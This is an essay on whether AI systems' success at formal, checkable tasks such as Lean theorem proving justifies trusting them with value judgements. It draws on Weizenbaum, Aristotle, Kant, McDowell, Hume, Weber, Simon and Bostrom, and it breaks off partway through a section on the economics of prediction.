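# Whether AI Success on Formal Tasks Justifies Handing Over Value Judgements

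## What the question asks, and how far formal success has gone

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat people at many tasks whose results a person or a program can check, such as proving theorems, writing software that passes a set of tests, and applying a stated rule to a case. Most of these systems are large language models, which developers first train to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A separate question is whether this record is a reason to let them make decisions that depend on what people value. That question builds on an old dispute in ethics over whether working out what is good is the same sort of work as working out what is true.

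### Formal tasks, value judgements and means to ends

A formal task has a test for success that is fixed in advance, and anyone can check the result without relying on their own values. Writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument, is a clear example, because the checker's opinion of the theorem doesn't affect whether the proof passes. Another is calculating the tax due on a given income from a published table of rates.

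A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, right, fair or worth pursuing, or about how to weigh such things against each other. A doctor makes one when deciding whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth. A town council makes one when dividing its budget between the library and the swimming pool, even if all its members agree on what each costs and how many people will use it.

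Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to given ends. A courier who finds the quickest route through forty addresses shows this skill, as does a farmer who finds the cheapest feed that meets a fixed list of nutritional requirements. Both of these tasks are also formal, but not every task that requires instrumental rationality is. A negotiator may have a definite end, such as settling a strike before Christmas, but no test that would show afterwards whether a different plan would have settled it at less cost. So even leaving values aside, a record on formal tasks is direct evidence about only part of instrumental rationality.

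Many decisions involve both facts and value judgements. For a speed limit on a road past a school, engineers can estimate how many injuries a lower limit would prevent and how many minutes drivers would lose, then check those estimates against later counts. But the traffic data can't settle how many minutes of driving time it is worth losing to prevent a child's broken leg.

### The inference and the three claims inside it

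People seldom write out the reasoning at issue in full. In steps, it runs:

1. AI systems excel at formal tasks.
2. Value judgement draws on the same ability.
3. So AI systems judge values well.
4. So AI systems may make decisions that depend on values.

The argument needs three separate claims to get from its first step to its last. The first, transfer of skill, is that a system good at formal tasks will also be good at value judgement. Step 2 offers a reason to believe this. The second, warrant to rely, is that formal success is enough evidence to trust a system's value judgements. Anyone who infers step 3 from step 1 is making this claim. The third, authority to decide, is that the system has the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the ability to make them well. Step 4 requires this authority, but it does not appear in steps 1 to 3.

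Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a hospital board is considering letting an AI system with a strong record in mathematics choose who gets a scarce treatment. The law lets the board delegate the choice, and all earlier systems with such records proved, on close examination, to be sound judges of hard cases as well. The board would then have good evidence and the system would have authority, but this particular system could still judge badly because its skill in mathematics had not transferred.

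In a different case, the system judges superbly and the law still permits the delegation, but the board has seen only the system's proofs, and nobody has ever compared skill at proofs with skill at anything else. The board would then have no warrant for delegating and would be right only by luck, as if it had hired a surgeon for his chess rating and he had turned out to be excellent.

A system could also judge extremely well, with years of relevant comparisons to support trusting it, and still have been given no standing to decide by any patient, court or legislature. Similarly, a neighbour who would pick a better school for somebody else's child has no standing to make that choice.

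Test scores can bear on transfer and warrant, but they cannot settle the question of authority on their own. A supporter of AI judgement also does not have to argue from formal success. They could skip steps 1 and 2 and test a system's value judgements directly, if there is a way to test them.

### The record in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of formal success because a program can check the results. OpenAI's February 2022 post *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* listed this among the field's attractions: "it has an automated way of determining whether a proof is successful". OpenAI's system searched for Lean proofs, trained on the ones that passed the check, and went on to harder statements. The checker therefore supplied training material as well as marking answers. The system reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems at roughly high-school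 level.

By September 2026, AI had nearly reached the maximum score on a far harder test, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model then solved the only problem in the set that no AI system had yet solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

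A larger and messier body of work followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs" without giving a number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. It also reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

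For more than half of the main results, then, correctness depended on people reading the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is worried about the part without Lean verification. Errors surfaced within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error led to all three withdrawals, because it broke the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier.

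The manuscripts vary a good deal in how far a reader can rely on them. One claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That proof has a Lean version, and the check has been separately replicated. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's own definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim. Another manuscript addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its argument depends on two other manuscripts from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues list as unconfirmed.

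Still larger results came in November. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Understanding AI's newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians said the next day that several proof-checkers had passed every step. On the 23rd OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, with a Lean version, of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported that Anthropic's Lean version had passed three independently written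 checkers, and that there was no public record yet of a full review by human mathematicians.

A Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from the formal premises. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had done this for the manuscripts.

In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model reached its solution in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that Hansen thinks the Lean code does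 solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

A case from November shows how heavily experts will rely on the checker. OpenAI had claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound (the harder half of the official problem, the "mass gap", remains open). A committee of five physicists accepted the proof after confirming that the Lean code matched the problem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could accept the proof anyway because the program had checked the steps. Where no such program exists, a person who cannot follow the reasoning has no comparable way to check it. Nor can a checker determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Mint's *Why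 are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists significance among the things that mathematicians must still assess for themselves.

Announced successes are also a poor guide to how often the systems fail. The 372 problems in the October release came out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to the model, a little over 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", and built a test that also counts failures. Bloom chose 68 open problems from a well-known collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each of five AI systems had $300 per problem to find a proof or disproof in Lean with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. The result shows that the headlines overstate what the systems can do unaided and on a fixed budget, but it hardly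 shows that they are weak, since no human had solved these problems either. A professional mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together, and its success does not reveal how much each contributed.

AI's record also varies between formal fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results from Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics at 170, but its 164 in software engineering is behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is small and both models are strong in both fields, so this is weak evidence against a single general ability. Understanding AI raises the bigger doubt that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Step 1 of the inference still holds up, provided that "excel" does not mean "seldom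 fail". These results give little support to Step 2, because none of them measured value judgement.

### Expected value, and the number that prediction leaves out

A decision that looks like arithmetic can still depend on a value judgement. To calculate an option's expected value, you multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its value and add the results, so you first have to judge how valuable each outcome is. In decision theory, a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency chooses as though maximising such a sum.

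A hospital has one treatment slot and two patients. Patient A has a 0.8 chance of gaining 5 years of life, and Patient B has a 0.5 chance of gaining 10 years. Each otherwise gains nothing. A's expected gain is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, and B's is 0.5 × 10 = 5 years. If the hospital considers only expected years gained, it treats B.

Now suppose A is worse off, having been ill since childhood, and the hospital thinks a year matters more when it goes to someone worse off. So it multiplies A's years by 1.5.

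| Patient | Chance of success | Years gained | Expected years | With A's years weighted by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A gets the treatment. The choice changes at a weight of 1.25, where A's 4.0 expected years times the weight equals B's 5.0. In general, A gets the treatment whenever the weight is greater than B's expected years divided by A's.

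Everything in that ratio is a prediction, and better predictions can change the decision. If a more accurate model put B's chance at 0.35, B's expected gain would drop to 3.5 years and A would get the slot without any extra weight. But the weight is not a prediction. Even if a perfect predictor showed that A would gain exactly 5 years and B exactly 10, the board would still have to decide whether A's years count for more than twice as much as B's. Economists who describe AI as lowering the cost of prediction call this remaining part judgement. Counting all years equally doesn't avoid this judgement, because it sets the weight at 1, which needs defending as much as 1.5 does. A survey could establish what weight most people would choose, but somebody would still have to decide whether the majority's weight should govern.

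There are four main positions on who or what should supply such a weight. The first is that choosing it takes a kind of judgement that differs from calculation and doesn't come with skill at proofs. The second is that machines should find the means, including the 0.8 and the 0.5, while people decide the ends, including the weight. The third, more optimistic position is that machines can learn to weigh A's years against B's well, just as they can learn other tasks. The fourth is that a system could choose the best weight every time and still have no right to impose it on A and B.

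## The view that judgement differs in kind from calculation

The best-known defence of the first position is *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose most famous persona played a psychotherapist. It disturbed him that people who used the program believed it was intelligent.

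### Weizenbaum's two claims

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. When a hospital's program multiplies a 0.8 chance by 5 years, it is deciding in this sense. When the hospital's board settles on counting a year for the worse-off patient as 1.5 years, it is choosing, and Weizenbaum would deny that the board could have calculated the 1.5.

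People can also calculate where they ought to judge. Weizenbaum quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the American officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) sees Arendt's clear influence on Weizenbaum's thinking. A council that split its budget by a points formula nobody had thought about would be open to the same criticism, even if it used no computer.

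Weizenbaum made two easily confused claims about computers. The first is that they cannot judge at all. He wrote that a computer reaches its decision by logic alone, so "judgment" is the wrong word for what is "nothing more than a determined calculation". The second is that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even ones they can perform. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum accepted that computers "can make judicial decisions" and "psychiatric judgments", and that some of these may be correct. He objected that computers reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

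Those two passages use the word "judgment" in opposite ways. John McCarthy (1976), one of the founders of AI research, thought this was typical of the book, and complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, so that "it is hard to pin down a definite viewpoint". Weizenbaum (1976) replied that McCarthy had misread him, and that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether through computing, science or religion, is enough to understand it. He objected to a list of his supposed main points, the first of which was that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book to be mostly about the second claim, and described its subject as the immorality of applying computers to tasks "that ought to be done only by humans".

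Weizenbaum had two arguments for that second claim. The first was that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This argument would lapse if someone found a way to make a computer wise. The second would still stand, because it objects to the bases of a computer's decisions, even the correct ones. A 1972 article of his, quoted by Berry, suggests one reason for this objection. Once people defer to a machine's answer, he wrote, "no human is any longer responsible" for it and nobody has a basis for challenging it. But a wise human judge who answered to nobody would raise the same worry, so it can't be what separates judgement from calculation. Older philosophers offer more help in drawing that distinction.

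### Practical wisdom, and the rule for applying rules

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. He observes that young people become good geometers and mathematicians but don't seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience and so takes time. A clever fifteen-year-old can follow a proof as well as her teacher because mathematics abstracts from nearly everything that experience teaches. Aristotle adds that in subjects whose starting points come from experience, the young repeat the words without conviction. Critics often make much the same complaint about language models, which learn from text.

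This is evidence that value judgement and formal work draw on different abilities, because people can be good at one without being good at the other. On its own the evidence is fairly weak, since the fifteen-year-old may have all the ability she needs and lack only experience.

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching a target, whether the target is good or bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also good character, which makes the target right. A person without good character would therefore not become wise by becoming cleverer, even over many years.

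Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that even someone who knows every rule needs a further ability, which he called judgement, to apply them. He remarked that a physician or a judge may have excellent rules in his head and still blunder in applying them. A hospital, for example, might have a rule to treat the worst-off patient first. To apply it, a doctor must recognise who is worst off. The hospital could add a second rule that the worst-off patient is the one with the fewest years to live, but someone would still have to decide whether that rule fits a patient with ten years left in constant pain. A third rule would raise the same problem. At some point the doctor has to see that the case falls under a rule without consulting another one.

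The regress is too broad an argument against machines. It applies to every rule, including the rules of Lean, which a computer applies correctly because its hardware carries out each step without needing a further rule. So something other than human judgement can stop the regress, at least where a rule's terms are purely formal. Kant's point has more force for terms such as "worst off", which have no fixed form that a checker could match.

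Kant also thought that people can use reason to judge whether an end is worth having, whereas David Hume had held that reason only serves desires that people already have. In Kant's view, reason rules out any plan that uses people merely as tools, however efficient the plan is. If he is right, an agent that finds the best means to every end it receives is using only part of reason.

### McDowell's argument that no rulebook is complete

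The philosopher John McDowell turned Aristotle's remarks into an argument in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). It runs roughly like this:

1. A kind person reliably sees what other people's feelings require of her. Since she gets this right reliably and not by luck, her sensitivity is a kind of knowledge.
2. Sometimes fairness or honesty matters more than anyone's feelings, and she has to see that too. Being good therefore takes a single sensitivity to everything that might matter.
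3. If this knowledge consisted of principles, anyone who had the principles and the facts could deduce what to do, much as one deduces a theorem.
4. But whenever someone writes such principles down, cases turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes even their author as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind. The principles never captured it.
5. So her knowledge doesn't consist of principles. She has to see, in each case, which fact matters most.

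The conclusion is the thesis of uncodifiability, that no finite set of rules captures what a good judge would decide in every case. To illustrate step 4, suppose a doctor starts with the rule "tell patients the whole truth". When a patient says he would rather not know, she adds an exception. When another patient who would rather not know has to choose between two operations, she adds an exception to the exception. Each time, she sees that the rule has gone wrong before she has a better one, so she must be relying on something other than the rule.

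The argument depends most on step 4, which McDowell supports by appeal to experience. He thinks any unprejudiced adult will find it obvious, and he cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. But gaps in every rulebook so far don't prove that every possible rulebook would have them. A utilitarian could also reply that one rule, "produce the most good", covers all cases. McDowell would probably answer that recognising what counts as good in a given case takes the sensitivity that the rule was meant to replace.

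McDowell spends much of the paper on a different objection, that judging without a formula would be arbitrary. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2, gets as far as 1,000, and continues 1,004, 1,008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. The pupil could also misread any formula the teacher offers him. On McDowell's account, everyone else continues the series in the same way only because they share a human sense of what is similar to what. He argues that if arithmetic can be rational on that basis, ethics can be too.

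McDowell treats calculation and judgement as alike, so his work is hard to use in support of a contrast between them. His view also faces a difficulty. He explains people's agreement on how to continue a number series by the human life they share, but computers continue the series correctly without sharing in that life. A follower of McDowell can reply that the computers' answers count as correct only by the standards of the people who use them. Even if that is so, the computers still give the answers those people want.

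### The argument against computers, from Dreyfus to Ganz

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied this argument to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time were trying to write down what an intelligent person knows as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that a person in a real situation also knows which few of those facts are relevant, and that rules for relevance would need further rules to say when they applied, which is Kant's regress again. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that rules belong to the early stages of learning. A beginner changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, while an experienced driver does it without thinking about numbers. On this view, a program that follows rules would always be a beginner, even if it were very fast.

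In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, updated the contrast for systems that learn from data. He calls what all present computers do "reckoning", and he admires it. For Smith, judgement is dispassionate thought suited to the actual situation, by someone committed to getting it right and acting responsibly. He doesn't say that only living things could have it. He worries that people will hand work that needs judgement to systems that can only reckon, and will come to expect no more than reckoning from each other.

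The argument returned in 2026 with an essay by the philosopher Sasha Mudd in the magazine Aeon. The essay, which Science and Culture quotes at length, opens with a computer scientist telling an audience that language models optimise, improve with experience, and are therefore intelligent. Mudd draws on Kant to reply that people can use reason not only to find means to an end but also to ask whether the end is "worthy of us in the first place". In Mudd's view, reason also lets a person act for the sake of something that has never existed, such as a reformed law, whereas a machine is only driven by its earlier states. Mudd had already warned in a column for Prospect that an instrumental view of intelligence would make human intelligence seem obsolete.

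Mudd makes a good case that there is more to reason than optimising. It is harder to conclude from this that a language model can't assess ends. Developers produce these models by optimisation, but how a mind came about doesn't settle which questions it can consider. Natural selection produced human brains by favouring whatever left more descendants, and people can still ask whether to have children.

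Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, tries to close this gap by definition. Moral autonomy in Kant's sense means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason, and a machine always follows rules that someone else imposes, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*. But this assumes that whatever a machine acquires in training remains someone else's rule, which few people would say about a child's upbringing. Other Kantians disagree with Hui. Peter Wolfendale, writing in Aeon, agrees that freedom is what makes humans unique, but argues that analysing its component parts might make it possible to rebuild it in machines.

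John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, draws on Aristotle to contrast practical wisdom with *techne*, which he describes as a set of procedures or fixed rules for producing things. He argues that AI is *techne* made into an object, so it can't deliberate about what is good. He sees a sign of this in the technology industry, where leaders whose programmers' work is increasingly automatic now talk about hiring for "taste". Taste means judging particular things without a rule that anyone could state beforehand. For example, elegance often involves simplicity, but a designer who just applies simplicity as a rule may well produce something barren.

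Ganz's point about taste is good, but his notion of *techne*, or craft, is more rigid than Aristotle's. In Aristotle's examples of medicine and navigation, practitioners of a craft must consider what suits the occasion, as people must in questions of conduct. So calling AI a craft doesn't show that it can only follow fixed procedures. Ganz's argument depends on AI being an "algorithmic sequence of steps", but the systems he has in mind fit that description only loosely.

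### Systems that learn from examples

A language model learns to recognise a cruel remark from examples, without written rules for doing so. The developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts human text well, then adjusts them further according to how people or other programs grade its answers. Developers may add written principles, but the model has to interpret those using what it has already learned from examples. If good judgement can't be reduced to rules, that is a problem for a programmer trying to write them, but not obviously for a system that doesn't rely on such rules.

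McDowell's point about uncodifiability concerns principles that a person could state and reason from, and the billions of numbers in a trained language model are not rules of that kind. Someone might still call the model a rulebook because those numbers fix how likely it is to give each possible reply. But if any finite mechanism counts as a rulebook, a human brain may be one too, since it is also a finite physical system that turns inputs into responses. Uncodifiability would then count against human judges as much as artificial ones.

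Kant and Aristotle were more favourable to learning from examples than the modern writers who cite them tend to be. Kant wrote that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught, and that the great benefit of examples is to sharpen it. Aristotle thought that a wise person learns from particular cases. A language model is trained on written accounts of far more cases than any person encounters, but neither philosopher considered whether reading many descriptions of grief could substitute for being bereaved.

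Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, do not need explicit rules, but he asked why a network should generalise from its examples as people do. He told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that had learned to pick out photographs with tanks in them. It failed on new photographs because the tanks in its examples had all been photographed in one kind of weather, and it had learned to recognise the weather. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, as Wittgenstein's pupil shows, and Dreyfus suspected that only a machine with human needs and a human body would prefer the patterns that people prefer.

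The prediction that a machine without a body could not take part in ordinary human speech and argument has largely failed. Language models have no bodies, yet they follow most ordinary patterns of both well enough for daily use. Their judgement in unfamiliar moral cases is still in doubt, because a model might have learned to rely on features that merely coincided with the right answers in its training examples.

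Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that replacing hand-written rules with learning does not affect whether a system judges. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible next words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and nothing favours a true continuation over a false one. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to value-sensitive judgement, and pair each with what a language model does instead. They pair value-sensitive judgement with probabilistic prediction. They argue that greater scale makes the output more fluent but does not make the process a search for truth.

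Results on formal tasks count against part of this view. OpenAI trained its 2022 theorem prover on the proofs that had passed the checker, which made valid steps more probable than invalid ones. Training can therefore make correct answers more probable if there is a reliable source of corrections. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that outside mechanisms can impose such constraints. Describing a system as predicting words also doesn't settle what it must work out to predict them. The examples of failure that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give can be tested, and they note improvement in some. One example is that a model may read "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark because it can't hear the tone of voice.

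For value judgement, however, there is no equivalent of Lean to correct a model. It learned about kindness and fairness from what people wrote and from the preferences of those who graded its answers. Its proofs are evidence of how well it learns where a checker exists. The view is strongest here, because it gives a good reason not to infer sound moral judgement from success in mathematics. It gives a much weaker reason to think that a system trained on human moral talk couldn't judge well. To show that, its defenders need an argument besides uncodifiability, and there are two main candidates.

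### Having something at stake

Smith proposes that commitment separates judgement from calculation. He draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose the hospital's program estimates that a treatment will give a patient five more years, but the patient would be unconscious for all of them. The program multiplies as usual, while a doctor who cares about the patient stops to ask whether "years gained" still measures anything worth having. According to Smith, only someone committed to the world that the categories describe will notice when they no longer fit it.

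The stake Smith means is a commitment to getting the matter right, which a judge should have even when she has nothing to gain. A personal interest is a different kind of stake, and courts remove judges who own shares in a company before them because such an interest makes decisions worse.

For this rejoinder to work, Smith would have to show that commitment does something training can't. A developer could include thousands of cases like the unconscious patient in the training data, and a model might learn to raise the question as often as a good doctor does. Smith would then have to find further cases, unlike anything in training, that committed people notice and models miss. Up to this point his rejoinder is about the quality of decisions, so experiments can support or undermine it. If models detected as much as people did and Smith still denied that they judged, he would be raising the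 question of performance versus competence and no longer giving a reason to expect worse decisions.

### Acting for the right reasons

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give two objections to weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. They first argue that such a weapon could not match human moral judgement, because moral judgement can't be codified. They then argue that even if it could, it still wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

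They compare it to a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country enters a just war against an enemy from that group, he enlists, and he kills only legitimate targets. He does nothing that a good soldier wouldn't do, yet many people would think it wrong to send him if someone with better motives could go. If they are right, an agent's motives matter as well as its actions. Kant made a similar point with a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business.

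Purves and his co-authors rely on two claims. The first is that machines don't act for reasons. Philosophers who think that belief and desire are a matter of how a system functions will not grant this for every possible machine. The second is that lacking the right reasons matters as much as having bad ones. The racist soldier is moved by hatred, which a machine is not, so a closer comparison might be a bored clerk who pays out the correct pension while thinking about something else. Hardly anyone would say that he wrongs the pensioner. Killing may be different, because a person who kills may owe it to the victim to have taken the victim's life seriously. It is less clear whether choosing between two patients is more like killing or more like paying pensions.

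Even if both points hold, the objection doesn't concern the quality of the decision, so no test score could answer it. But Purves and his co-authors treat it as one consideration among others and allow that a large enough gain in lives saved could outweigh it.

The objection also weakens if people make the decisions and use the system only for advice, since a hospital board can act for reasons even if its software can't. But the board would have to understand the advice and agree with it, whereas the physicists could accept the Yang–Mills proof without fully following it. If the board weighted one patient's years at 1.5 only because a reliable model produced that figure, it would have a reason to trust the model but no reason of its own for favouring that patient.

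## The view that machines should find the means and people set the ends

The second position avoids this problem by having people set the weight. The hospital's board would decide openly and in advance that a year for the worse-off patient counts 1.5 times as much. The AI system would estimate each patient's chances and apply the weight. People could later check its estimates against what happened, much as Lean checks a proof. The board could explain why it chose 1.5, and patients who disagreed would know whom to argue with.

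Someone can hold this view without deciding whether a machine could ever make value judgements. They need only think that the machine has a track record of finding means and none of setting ends. People already divide work this way when a couple hires an architect. The couple choose how many bedrooms they want and how much they will spend, and the architect works out where the walls go.

### Hume, Weber and Simon

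The idea that reason finds means and something else supplies ends owes most to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he said that reason compares ideas, as in mathematics, and works out causes and effects. He argued that neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such aim the arithmetic is no use to him. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean desires and emotions of every kind.

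His argument was that a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. Being angry is no more a claim about the world than being thirsty or being over five feet tall. Reason can therefore correct a desire only indirectly, by showing that it depends on a false belief or that the chosen means won't work. A man who wants to drink from a glass will stop wanting to when he learns that it holds petrol. But if he makes no such mistake, Hume thought, it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. (Hume's better-known remark that no "ought" follows from an "is" is a separate claim.)

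The sociologist Max Weber accepted much of this division but thought that people could be rational about values too. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he distinguished instrumentally rational action, in which a person weighs means, ends and side effects, from value-rational action, in which a person does something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever the consequences. A pacifist who refuses to fight, even though he expects the war to go on without him, is value-rational. Weber also described a mixed case, in which someone chooses between competing ends by conviction and then calculates only about the means, as the hospital's board would.

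In his lecture "Science as a Vocation" (1917), Weber accepted that science could help people choose their ends, up to a point. They can use it to work out what they would have to give up for an end and whether two of their ends conflict, but not to decide whether an end is worth the sacrifice. An AI system could give the same help, for instance by proving that no budget can meet all of a council's promises, but the council would still have to choose which promise to break.

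Herbert Simon brought the distinction into the study of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argued that decisions follow from factual premises, which describe the world and can in principle be tested by observation, and value premises, which state what ought to happen and can't be tested that way. One of his examples was an army manual's advice that surprise is essential to a successful attack. The advice combines the value premise "attack successfully" with the factual premise that attacks succeed only by surprise, and evidence from past battles can test only the factual premise. Simon concluded that an expert can call a decision correct only relative to an aim. He thought democratic institutions were justified mainly as a way of settling the aims, because expertise couldn't settle them.

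Simon later became one of the founders of AI. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. This work didn't change his mind about ends. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he called reason "a gun for hire", meaning that it can serve any goal, good or bad.

In Simon's terms, a formal task already includes a value premise. Whoever sets the task has decided that this theorem should have a proof or that this program should pass these tests, and the score measures only how well the system meets that goal. Two systems could have the same score in mathematics even if one would weight the worse-off patient's years at 1.5 and the other at zero, because marking a proof doesn't involve that weight. On this view, the record doesn't show how well a system would choose ends, because people chose them when they set the tasks, and higher scores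 on the same tasks wouldn't show it either.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a system far more intelligent than any person might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that may not stay intelligent for long because its main goal is to become stupid.

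The thesis resembles Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs about what is good can move a person to act without any desire, which Hume denied, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override such beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man will arrange agony for Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Monday, and he may plan this flawlessly. Parfit thought him irrational, but Bostrom counts him as intelligent, because by intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality.

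The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physical machines. Both versions are claims about what is possible, which limits their use here. A person of almost any height could in principle have almost any weight, yet height is still a fair guide to weight because the two go together among actual people. Skill at proofs and good values might likewise go together among the AI systems that companies build, perhaps because the same developers train for both. The thesis doesn't rule this out, though it does show that nobody can assume it.

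In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object to defining intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals an agent has. Much of AI research treats intelligence this way, which they call the instrumentality thesis. Intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They think choosing between these definitions is itself a question of values, since it affects whether people build machines that serve any goal or machines that can question the goals they receive.

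Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he says he is using "intelligence" in a narrow sense. The wider sense doesn't support the inference from formal success either. If intelligence includes judging goals, then a record in mathematics shows only part of a system's intelligence and leaves out the part the hospital needs to know about. The objection is a stronger challenge to the division of labour itself, because people who set the ends may want a machine that questions those ends. If the board tells the system to save money by turning away patients who miss an appointment, a system that only finds means will do so efficiently, while one that can assess goals might point out that these patients are often the sickest.

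### What cheaper prediction does to the value of judgement

If people set the ends, better machines could make that work more valuable or less. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models this question economically. It treats recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, defined as using known information to generate new information. Judgement here means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. Standard decision theory assumes these payoffs are known, but in this model finding them takes time and only people can do it.

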